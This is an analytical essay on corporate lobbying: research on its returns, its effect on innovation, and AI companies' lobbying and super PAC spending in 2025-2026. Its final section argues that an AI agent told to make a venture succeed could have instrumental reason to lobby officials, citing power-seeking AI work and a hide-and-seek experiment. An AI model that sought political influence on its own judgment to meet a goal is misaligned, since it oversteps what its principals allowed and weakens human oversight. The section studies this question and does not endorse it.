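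Huneeus and Kim used their estimates to simulate an American economy in which lobbying brought no benefit, and concluded that lobbying reduces the country's productivity by 22%. In their model, lobbying helps politically active firms grow at the expense of more productive ones and discourages new firms from starting. A loss that large is hard to believe, given that lobbying costs about $3.5 billion a year and only around 12% of public firms do it. The simulation also relies on the estimated 3% revenue effect, so any doubts about that estimate apply to the 22% figure too.

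Disclosure reports also leave out "dark money" and super PACs. Dark money is political spending by non-profit groups that don't have to name their donors, and it reached almost $320 million in 2012. Super PACs can raise unlimited sums for election campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. There were 83 of them in 2010 and almost 2,400 in the 2018 elections, when they raised $1.5 billion. Counting this spending would lower the estimated return on a firm's political budget if it brought the firm no extra benefit, but researchers often can't tell which firms paid.

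American data on who meets whom are scarce, but the European Commission publishes records of its senior officials' meetings with companies. *Firm Lobbying in the European Union* (Wiedemann, 2022) matched more than 3,600 of these meetings from 2014 to 2019 with the grants and contracts the Commission awarded. After a company met a commissioner or the commissioner's staff, the money it received from that commissioner the next year more than doubled. Wiedemann suggests that companies learn in these meetings what a winning application should contain, or influence the criteria before the Commission publishes them.

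Companies that expect a grant may also ask for a meeting, so Wiedemann used two instruments to isolate the effect of meetings. One was shared nationality, since a French company is more likely to meet a French commissioner. The other was exposure to the tariffs that the United States imposed in 2018, which led some industries to seek help in Brussels. Both suggested that meetings do increase grants. Shared nationality made far less difference to companies that never met the Commission, which suggests that commissioners weren't simply favouring companies from home. The doubling should still be read with care, because the company received nothing in about 98% of the combinations of company, commissioner and year. It therefore combines companies that won a grant for the first time with those that won a bigger one. For small firms, the link between meetings and grants was not statistically significant.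 Wiedemann counted meetings instead of money, so his study can't be used to calculate a return per euro.

*The Market for Political Influence* combines several methods to estimate the total benefit, counting tax, regulatory and trade benefits as well as contracts. Its estimate is $800 billion to $1.2 trillion. The range depends on an assumption about how much of the benefit comes through contracts, the kind of quantity that other research has been unable to measure.

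The largest gap in the evidence is regulation, which matters more to many technology firms than any grant. Wiedemann could study the effect of lobbying on regulation only through share prices, which rose slightly more for companies that had met the responsible commissioner before a new rule appeared. He also describes how, in 2014, the Commission was considering high-speed road tests that might have exposed how much some cars really polluted. Volkswagen emailed the Commission that the tests "must be deleted", and they did not appear in the final proposal. The email cost Volkswagen almost nothing, but no one outside the Commission can say whether the tests would have been dropped anyway.

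## Do technology firms succeed because of political work, or does success pay for it?

Most firms don't lobby. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 American public companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that only 10% reported any federal lobbying. Public companies are mostly large, so the share among all American businesses must be much smaller. If political work were a routine part of commercial success, we would expect far more of these companies to have lobbied.

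The 10% figure leaves out some political work. Federal reports don't cover Tesla's campaigns in state legislatures or Uber's in city halls. Many small firms also pay a trade group to lobby for them, and the US Chamber of Commerce advertised that 96% of its members had 100 employees or fewer. But a firm that pays Chamber dues hasn't made politics part of its plan for a product.

### Few firms start, and few stop

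A company that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next, and in a typical year 96% of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before. Companies that lobbied sold about four times as much as those that did not, but among companies that lobbied, sales were only weakly related to how much they spent on it.

Kerr and colleagues attribute this to the cost of starting to lobby. A firm has to find a lobbyist, teach the lobbyist its business and learn which officials matter. Suppose this costs $500,000, and lobbying on a tax bill would then earn the firm $200,000 a year for two years, after paying the lobbyist. A newcomer would lose $100,000, while a firm that already had a lobbyist would gain $400,000. The same firms might also lobby every year just because their needs stay the same. To check this, the researchers compared firms with similar sales,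 staff and research spending, and allowed for lasting differences between firms. Having lobbied last year still raised the chance of lobbying this year by 44 percentage points in one of their models and 65 in another.

A change in immigration law allowed a more direct test. American technology companies hire many foreign engineers on H-1B visas, which are temporary and limited in number. In 2004 the annual limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 because an earlier law expired, on a date Congress had fixed years before. Among 171 companies with many patents, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6% to 12% in a year. All the companies lobbying on it in 2004 had lobbied on at least one issue in 2003, though only half had lobbied on skilled immigration. In the full sample of 3,260 companies, only Nike took up the issue after 2003 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three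 years. Almost none of the firms that relied heavily on the visas but had no lobbyist took it up. Some may have left the lobbying to Microsoft, since a higher limit would have helped every employer that applied.

Microsoft spent more on federal lobbying than any other company in the sample, $58 million over the nine years. It was already one of the world's largest companies when the period began, so this spending can't explain how it became one.

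### Does lobbying replace invention?

A firm with political connections may stop inventing because it has found an easier way to make money, or it may invent more if those connections make its inventions safer to invest in. Researchers have found evidence for both.

Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018), in *Connecting to Power*, matched Italian company accounts, payrolls, patents and election results from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected if one of its employees also held local political office. Local politicians in Italy issue many of the permits and licences that businesses need. On average, 4.5% of the firms in an industry were connected, but these firms accounted for a third of employment. Among the twenty largest firms in each market, the market leaders had the most politicians per 100 office workers and the fewest patents, which the researchers call the "leadership paradox".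 The differences in the number of politicians were small, ranging from roughly 2.3 to 2.7 per 100. The comparison is also between different firms, so it doesn't show that a firm invents less as it hires politicians.

Close elections provide better evidence about cause and effect, because when two parties are almost level, luck largely decides which firms have an employee on the winning side. Akcigit and colleagues found that in the year after such an election, firms on the winning side increased their staff by about 4 percentage points more than firms on the losing side. They found no clear difference in productivity growth, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 points slower to 5 points faster. Part of the staffing gap may also reflect weaker growth at the losing firms, which might have been counting on a contract or permit that never came.

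Falling behind competitors can lead American companies to lobby more. *Lobbying Behind the Frontier* (Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi, 2021) studied how 3,212 American companies reacted as Chinese imports grew between 1999 and 2017. Because American demand also affects imports, the researchers used the change in Chinese imports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's own growth. The average rise in Chinese imports led companies to increase their lobbying by about 31% over each period of three or four years. The increase came from companies below their industry's average in measures such as sales, research spending or sales per employee, while the effect on companies above the average was indistinguishable from zero.

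Bombardini and colleagues suggest that weaker firms lobby because they can't afford to solve their problems by innovating. They also suggest that competition makes it easier for these firms to organise, because the best firms move into new products and the worst close, leaving a smaller group with a common problem. As Mancur Olson would have predicted, firms in this smaller group are less tempted to leave the work to others. A later study, *Lobbying or Innovation* (Cutinelli Rendina, 2023), estimated the increase in lobbying at about 35% every four years and found that firms lobbied on many subjects that affected their competitiveness, not especially on trade.

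The 31% figure needs some care because the researchers replaced zero spending with one dollar and then measured changes in logarithms. On that scale, going from nothing to $100,000 is a change about 17 times as large as doubling an existing budget. The result may therefore mostly describe firms that started or stopped lobbying. Smaller companies are less likely to have a lobbyist already, so this method could also exaggerate the contrast between them and the leaders.

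This also makes the result harder to reconcile with the visa study, in which firms without lobbyists hardly ever started lobbying. The most likely explanation is that firms had more at stake from Chinese competition. A shortage of visas made hiring harder, but Chinese competition could close a factory, which would justify the cost of starting to lobby.

The findings on Italian market leaders and struggling American manufacturers can be partly reconciled. Large firms do more political work at any given time, while smaller or weaker ones may increase theirs more when a competitor threatens them. Which firms lobby also depends on the issue. According to *Lobbying for Globalization*, large companies that trade internationally dominate American lobbying on free trade agreements, and they lobby in favour of the agreements.

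### The dispute over R&D

American public companies that lobby are more likely than others to spend on research and development (R&D). Hossein Dad and Nguyen (2024) report in *Lobbying, Innovation and Aggregate Productivity* that 43.4% of these companies spend on R&D, 14.7% lobby, and 8% do both. If the two activities were unrelated, about 6.4% would do both. Among companies that do both, 10% more lobbying goes with about 1% more R&D.

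But companies with valuable inventions could lobby more because they have more to protect, which could explain the link. Hossein Dad and Nguyen therefore used an instrument similar to Huneeus and Kim's, based on local politicians' moves between congressional committees. With this correction, the relationship reversed, and 10% more lobbying reduced R&D by about 8%.

That is a very large effect. The average company in their data that both lobbies and does R&D spends $1.48 million on lobbying and $790 million on R&D. An extra $148,000 of lobbying would cut its R&D by about $64 million, so the company can't just be moving money from one budget to the other. For the estimate to be right, political favours would have to make invention far less worthwhile. The estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% range runs from a 16% cut in R&D to no change, and the instrument scored 9.6 on a standard test of strength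 for which the usual minimum is about 10. The instrument also has the same weakness as Huneeus and Kim's, since politicians may help local companies that don't lobby.

Hossein Dad and Nguyen then built a model in which firms can raise their profits by lobbying or by doing research that makes them more productive over time. They set its parameters to match the American economy, including their estimate of how lobbying affects R&D. Without lobbying, the model economy is 3.5% more productive because firms do more research. This figure depends on the R&D estimate, so it has the same weaknesses. Huneeus and Kim, who modeled a different mechanism, calculated 22% in 2018 but had reduced that to 6% by 2021.

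Ovtchinnikov, Reza and Wu (2020), in *Political Activism and Firm Innovation*, reached the opposite conclusion about campaign donations. After the Republicans' surprise win in the 1994 congressional elections, Newt Gingrich unexpectedly made four junior congressmen committee chairmen. Companies that had already donated to those four now had a connection to a chairman. Their patent applications rose from an average of 4.8 in 1994 to 8.4 in 1999, while those of comparison companies hardly changed.

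Ovtchinnikov and colleagues think the donors were getting information. Research is expensive and hard to reverse, so a company that can't tell what Congress will do has reason to wait, while one that hears early can invest sooner. The researchers also found smaller increases in innovation at other firms in the same industry or area. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), by contrast, concluded that for Italy as a whole the gains from connections did not make up for lower growth and less movement of workers and capital between firms.

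These findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Employing a councillor, hiring a lobbyist and donating to a candidate are different activities, and a company can file more patents without spending more on research. But the two American results on innovation are hard to reconcile completely, and both are fragile. The experiment involved only four chairmen and took place during a technology boom that may have favoured some donors more than others. The evidence doesn't establish that lobbying generally crowds out invention, though it gives more reason to suspect this of firms defending a market position than of firms trying to enter a market.

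### Entry, protection or wealth

Successful firms might do political work for any of three reasons. They may need officials to act before they can sell anything. They may want protection once they are large and have something to lose. Or they may hire lobbyists just because they are rich enough to afford them, in which case the lobbying may change little.

Drugs, aviation and taxis are the usual examples of market entry, but they involve different kinds of work. A new firm clearly needs politics only where the existing rules offer no usable way in. A drug company must satisfy regulators before its first sale, but this is mainly a matter of complying with rules that already let new products in, by submitting clinical trial results. A new American airline had no such route before 1978, because the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a trunk carrier in decades. The law or the board's policy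 had to change first. Taxi apps were in between, since Uber could start without permission and fight over the rules afterwards.

The timing of political work and what happened to rivals help tell these explanations apart. If firms need political work to enter a market, they should do it before they have much revenue, and similar firms that fail to get the decision they need should never get started. If political work protects firms from competition, it should come after they grow, and fewer rivals should enter. If it is only a by-product of wealth, firms that receive unexpected money should lobby more but gain nothing from the lobbying.

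In the Italian elections, firms grew faster when luck put their politician on the winning side, which suggests that wealth is not the whole explanation. But growth also leads to political work. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) compared the combined lobbying spending of merging American companies before and after their mergers, from 1999 to 2017. After the average merger, spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15% to 35%. Merging also raised the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points.

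Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that lobbying increased before mergers, as it might have if companies were lobbying to get them approved. The effect of mergers on lobbying was stronger when the companies were in the same industry. This fits lobbying for protection better than it fits wealth alone, since buying a company in an unrelated industry should then have had much the same effect. Two competitors that merge have more to gain from a favourable rule because they no longer compete away part of the benefit. However, early results from McCarty and Shahshahani did not suggest a strong relationship between how concentrated markets are and how concentrated lobbying is.

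Evidence from Italy also partly supports the entry story. Akcigit and colleagues measured red tape by counting how often newspaper articles about an industry used words such as "license" and "bureaucracy". Industries with more red tape had many more politically connected firms, while industries that sold more to the government did not. In markets where the share of connected firms was 10 percentage points higher, the yearly rate at which new firms entered was about 0.3 points lower, and the share of new firms that started with a connection was about 2.3 points higher. These are only correlations, but they suggest that when political connections protect existing firms, new firms can need connections of their own to enter. Tesla similarly had to fight in state after state over laws that protected car dealers.

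A better test of whether success pays for lobbying would follow companies that received a windfall unrelated to policy, to see whether they hired lobbyists and whether the lobbying helped them. To study market entry, researchers would need to compare start-ups that narrowly won a decision from officials with start-ups that narrowly lost.

### The firms nobody studies

Such a comparison is difficult because firms that fail tend to disappear. Suppose 200 start-ups each bet on changing a law, and ten succeed and become famous. Someone who studies only those ten will find that they all did political work and may conclude that political work leads to success, even though the other 190 did it too. Uber and Airbnb are like the famous ten, and even their defeats are well known only because the companies survived them.

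Large datasets don't necessarily fix this. Kerr and colleagues included only companies with complete records for all nine years, which leaves out any that failed, were bought or went public during that time. This was a reasonable way to separate the decision to lobby from the decision to enter or leave business, but it means we can't tell from their figures whether lobbying helps a young firm survive.

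The Italian data are better for this purpose because they cover firms of all sizes, including those that closed. Among firms of similar size and market share, those with a political connection were about 8% less likely to close in a given year, or about 24% less likely if the politician held a high office, such as mayor. Some of the difference may be selection, because a politician looking for a job would probably avoid a firm about to fail.

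Survivorship bias can also make politics look less important than it is. If a rule is strict enough, nobody starts a company that would break it. Lists of failed start-ups omit the airlines that investors didn't fund between 1938 and 1978 because they expected federal regulators to reject them. A study of existing firms would find few that needed a change in the law to get started, partly because the law had stopped others from starting.

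### Which ventures need politics, and when

A venture needs political work early if a rule blocks its first sales and it can't comply, get permission or find a way around it. New airlines faced this before deregulation, and driverless taxis face it in New York today. A venture also needs political work early if the government is its only customer and has closed the contract to bids, as SpaceX found with military launches.

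When the rules already provide a route to approval, as they do for most new drugs and commercial rocket launches, a firm needs people from the beginning who understand the regulator. It needs to change the rules only if they don't fit its product. Most software and consumer electronics firms need neither at first. They usually turn to politics later, once they are large enough to attract regulators or have a market position worth defending, and by then their success pays for it. An established manufacturer may also turn to politics when it is losing to competitors, so its lobbying is a poor sign of technical strength.

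The cost of starting political work is hardest on firms that need it before they can enter their market. Microsoft could pay for lobbyists out of its profits, but a start-up that the law keeps out of its market has none. Uber could fight city after city because investors were willing to cover its losses.

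## How do AI companies try to shape the rules for AI?

OpenAI didn't need government permission to release ChatGPT in 2022. Like most software companies, the early AI developers could launch a product and leave politics for later. This had changed by 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, whose Claude models went offline while the company scrambled to negotiate. The government also delayed OpenAI's latest model. Both companies, their executives and their investors had already begun to spend heavily on politics.

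### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. Its growth looks steepest when measured from the first quarter of 2025, when it spent $360,000 and OpenAI spent $560,000. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026).

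They still spend much less than the largest technology companies. The spending figures in the table come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The lobbying subjects come from the companies' filings, as reported by Axios, including in its earlier article *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | Lobbying, second quarter of 2026 | Some subjects it listed in the first half of 2026 |
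|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $3.57 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military procurement |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing, privacy |

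Meta spent more than Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. It was also the biggest spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). For the same quarter, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the table's figures add up to $4.4 million. The two counts must differ in what they include, so the $7.5 million can't simply be added to the table as the next quarter's figure.

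Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) gives a much larger figure of almost $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025. Lobbying reports give one total per client, not divided by subject, so this figure may include money spent on other issues.

The reports also list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not what it asked for. According to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), in the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make American chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before foreign ones. Nvidia lobbied on export control reform. Anthropic needs chips and Nvidia sells them abroad, so their interests differ, but the reports don't show which side each company took.

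Disagreements between AI companies can be easier to see in state politics. In April 2026 Munis reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting opposing bills in Illinois. OpenAI's preferred bill would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and created a system for reporting dangerous incidents. It therefore makes little sense to add up the industry's lobbying as if it all had the same aim.

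The growth in lobbying fits two of the explanations for why successful firms do political work. Officials had started to make decisions that could stop AI companies from selling their models, which gave the companies a reason to lobby, and the companies had become rich enough to afford it. The figures can't separate these explanations, because the companies' wealth and their problems with government grew at the same time.

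### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending was far larger and came mainly from two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

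Brockman gave his own money, while Anthropic gave company money to Public First Action, a non-profit related to the super PACs. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported the first $20 million in February. Anthropic said it gave because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported a second $20 million in July. The two gifts totaled about six times what Anthropic had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2025.

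Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money to Public First Action could not go towards elections. Yet Earle reports that the non-profit gave $3 million to a PAC supporting a congressional candidate. These reports can both be true if the $3 million came from other donors. But the restriction then limits election spending less than it appears to, because Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for its other work and have more left over for elections.

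The candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Other counts are lower; Sledge puts the total for both sides at $21.3 million. Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had helped to defeat an author of a law it disliked, but the winner seemed likely to support similar laws. An advocate quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated, and guessed that it knew it wasn't responsible for the result.

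In the Bores race, the most expensive one, the network that favours stronger rules spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and still lost. That spending also contradicts the common claim that all the money opposes regulation. The head of a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, for example, told POGO that all of it was "on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

Campaign advertisements often avoided AI regulation, the issue that had motivated their funders. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 airing. It called Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate, a "MAGA warrior" and referred to technology investment as a way to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but his voters can hardly have been endorsing Leading the Future's views on AI regulation, which the advertisement didn't mention.

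The networks were more cautious before the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

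AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most results reported since the election combine these PACs with the cryptocurrency industry's, which spent about $170 million. By the day after the vote, the side that the AI and cryptocurrency PACs supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

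A PAC can raise its success rate without changing any results by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The same selection effect inflates estimates of the return on lobbying.

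The losses are hard to interpret too. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many Republicans would have lost with or without AI money. Stan notes that most Republicans supported by either network lost, including those backed by the side that wants more regulation. Super PACs can also benefit their donors by influencing sitting legislators. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent against a colleague may hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, and a safe incumbent may remember a donor's support. White thinks that much of the crypto PACs' power in Congress came from fear of such spending, and that their defeats have weakened it.

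The threat doesn't work on everyone. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He made the AI industry's political money a theme of his state Senate campaign, and Axios reported in June that he had won.

### What researchers have measured

Dickinson gives three reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. Researchers have tried to check this expectation by interviewing experts, counting news reports and analysing what companies submit to agencies.

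Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry gains influence. The channel they raised most often, in 15 of the interviews, was agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. They also mentioned funding academic research, managing the information that reaches officials, and the companies' prestige. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Interviews are a good way to discover channels that leave no public record, but these reflect the beliefs of a small group of informed people and can't measure how much any channel changed a policy.

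Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to count instances of influence. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation and developed a list of 27 "capture mechanisms", from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles and recorded the mechanisms they saw. They found 249 instances. The most common types were influencing public debate, such as by minimising the risks of AI, and evading existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The most frequent argument against rules was that regulation stifles innovation.

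The number depends heavily on the choice of articles. Of the 100, 25 came from the experts' own collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were a sample of Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving to or from industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Lobbying is obviously more common than the 3% figure suggests, because a routine meeting with a legislator's staff isn't news in the way a lawsuit or a summit is.

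The labels also required a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled disagreements by discussion and dropped a label if either thought the evidence was too weak. Birhane and colleagues say the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. By the stricter tests that scholars of capture use, most of the 249 are attempts at influence, and some might have failed. For example, the count could include a company's claim that its conduct was legal even if the company went on to lose the copyright case.

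American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. Wendy Wagner's idea of information capture predicts that industry will use such opportunities to overwhelm agencies with technical material. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then used a language model to extract every source the comments cited.

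In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. Governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate businesses did. Citing one's own work was common in every kind of organisation, and businesses weren't unusually likely to do it. More than half of these self-citations came from 38 commenters, which included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. The researchers concluded that there was little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

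This is the most direct test so far, but it covers only one route. "Business" here means any company that commented, not only AI developers. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the detailed argument to the groups that represent them. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information, because an AI company's advantage lies largely in what it knows about its own models, and it can describe an internal test without citing anything. The researchers also don't know whether the comments affected officials, because many of the 40 proceedings haven't led to a rule.

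### When a company asks for regulation

Wei's experts feared that the industry would get too little regulation, whereas critics of Anthropic accuse it of seeking too much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

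Sacks had made a similar accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules and that the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Large firms do sometimes seek rules for this reason, so the suspicion is fair. Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its requirements. There is also a public-interest case for his new plan. If advanced models are dangerous, a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't, and only a law can slow them all.

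The dispute is partly about motives, which are hard to prove and may not matter much. Amodei could sincerely fear the technology and still propose a law that helps his company, and a law proposed for selfish reasons could still protect the public. It's more useful to ask who would bear the costs of a proposed law.

As an invented example, if the tests and evaluators cost each company $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it on them, and one with $200 million would spend 25%. Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue would remove the burden on the small company, but if it grew to $600 million, it would have to spend about 8% of its revenue. Sacks's argument is much stronger against a law that covers everyone than against one with a high threshold. Even a high threshold could protect the leaders from the company just behind them.

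The waiting period is less obviously good for the leaders. If every company has to wait 90 days at the same stage of development, a company that is three months ahead stays three months ahead. If the rule covers only the most capable model at any time, or foreign competitors ignore it, the leader could lose its entire lead. A company seeking protection would therefore want a wait that binds every competitor, including foreign ones, at the same stage.

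A rule also places little burden on a company if it requires what the company already does. Anthropic already publishes a safety policy, so it could easily comply with much of the Illinois bill it prefers. But OpenAI and Google publish such policies too, so the bill would give Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals. A government power to block training could be a greater burden, because Anthropic could not be sure of controlling how officials used it. The current administration is unlikely to favour Anthropic after their 2026 disputes involving the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, although a company may hope for friendlier officials later.

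If self-interest counts against Anthropic, it also counts against the companies and investors who want fewer rules. OpenAI would benefit from the Illinois bill that limited developers' liability, and the venture capitalists who fund Leading the Future would benefit from lighter regulation of the companies they own. A single national standard could help small companies that can't keep track of fifty state laws, but it could also replace strong state laws with a weak federal one, which might amount to corrosive capture.

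Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed an earlier call by Amodei for a slowdown. They might have done so because they all feared the same danger, or because their established companies wanted to keep newcomers out.

Congress hasn't passed Amodei's plan, so nobody can yet check whether it reduces competition or makes AI safer. The drafting process could provide better evidence. Sacks's accusation would be stronger if Anthropic privately asked legislators for thresholds and deadlines that suited its own position, or withdrew its support when they exempted smaller rivals. The accusation would be much harder to defend if Anthropic kept lobbying for the law after amendments had removed its commercial advantage. Lobbying reports don't record what a company asked for, so someone would have to publish the drafts and letters that companies send to legislators.

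## Would an AI told to make a venture succeed have reason to engage in politics?

When Anthropic or OpenAI lobbies Congress, people have decided that it should. An AI agent in charge of a company would face some of the same choices, and a simple argument suggests that it would sometimes come to the same conclusion. The argument has four premises:

1. The venture's success depends on what officials decide.
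2. The agent understands this.
3. Influencing those officials is among the best options it has.
4. Nothing in the agent's values or limits rules this out.

If all four premises are true, the agent has a reason to engage in politics as a means to the venture's success, even if it doesn't want power or have any opinion about government. This is an inference about how a competent planner would behave, not a finding about any existing agent, and any of the premises could be false.

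### Knowing that officials matter

Most ventures don't depend on officials in the way the argument requires, so it applies only to some, such as rocket companies and driverless taxis. Whether it applies also depends on the owner's instructions. Designing a cheaper engine doesn't require an official's approval, but if the owner asks the agent to make the rocket company succeed, getting a launch licence is part of the job.

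The agent also has to know that officials can affect the venture. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses the term "strategic awareness" for a system whose plans rest on a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain from power over people and its surroundings. An agent could see a reason to lobby with less understanding than that. It could hardly run a rocket company, for example, without knowing about launch licences.

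Predicting what would change an official's mind is harder than learning the law. An AI agent could know a licensing statute thoroughly and still misjudge how a senator would react to an email from a machine. But human managers also lobby without knowing whether it will work, and most campaigns to change a policy fail. An agent that understood officials poorly would still have a reason to lobby, though it would be worse at it.

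There is some evidence that AI systems discover useful means that nobody pointed out to them. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the way into their room, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. The players weren't rewarded for having the ramp, but controlling it affected who won, and an official's approval could matter to a company's agent in the same way. The comparison is limited because the simulated world was very simple, it isn't clear how much planning the players did, and OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage them from grabbing things.

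### Politics against engineering

Even if the agent knows that officials matter, improving the product may be a better way to win their approval than engaging in politics. Suppose a venture is worth $500 million if officials approve it and nothing if they refuse, and the chance of approval is 30%. Each percentage point added to that chance is worth $5 million. The table compares some options using invented numbers.

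| Option | Cost | Points added to the chance of approval | Expected gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying campaign | $2 million | 3 | $13 million |
| Redesign of the product | $5 million | 10 | $45 million |
| Campaign and redesign | $7 million | 13 | $58 million |
| A second redesign | $20 million | 2 | −$10 million |

An agent that could choose only one option should redesign the product. But it can usually do both, and the campaign is still worth $13 million after the redesign if its effect stays the same. Political work can therefore be worth doing even when engineering is worth more. It becomes the best remaining option once the agent has made all the good technical improvements, which here means after the first redesign.

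The combined effect might differ from the sum of the two. A safer product might persuade officials without any campaign, or it might make a campaign more convincing by providing better evidence.

A redesign that delays the launch can also favour politics, because approval is worth less if a competitor takes part of the market in the meantime. With these numbers, the campaign alone beats the redesign alone if the delay would cost more than $80 million of the $500 million. An agent judged on this year's results would have even more reason to choose the faster option.

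The example's weakest assumption is that $2 million buys three points. Karam Kang's estimates for energy bills ranged from only 0.021 to 0.415 points. Effects of that size would be worth between $105,000 and about $2.1 million in the example, so a $2 million campaign would lose nearly all its money at the low end and barely break even at the high end. An agency deciding on one permit may be easier to influence than Congress. Still, an agent that had learned about lobbying mainly from famous victories would overestimate its effect, and might lobby less if it knew the research.

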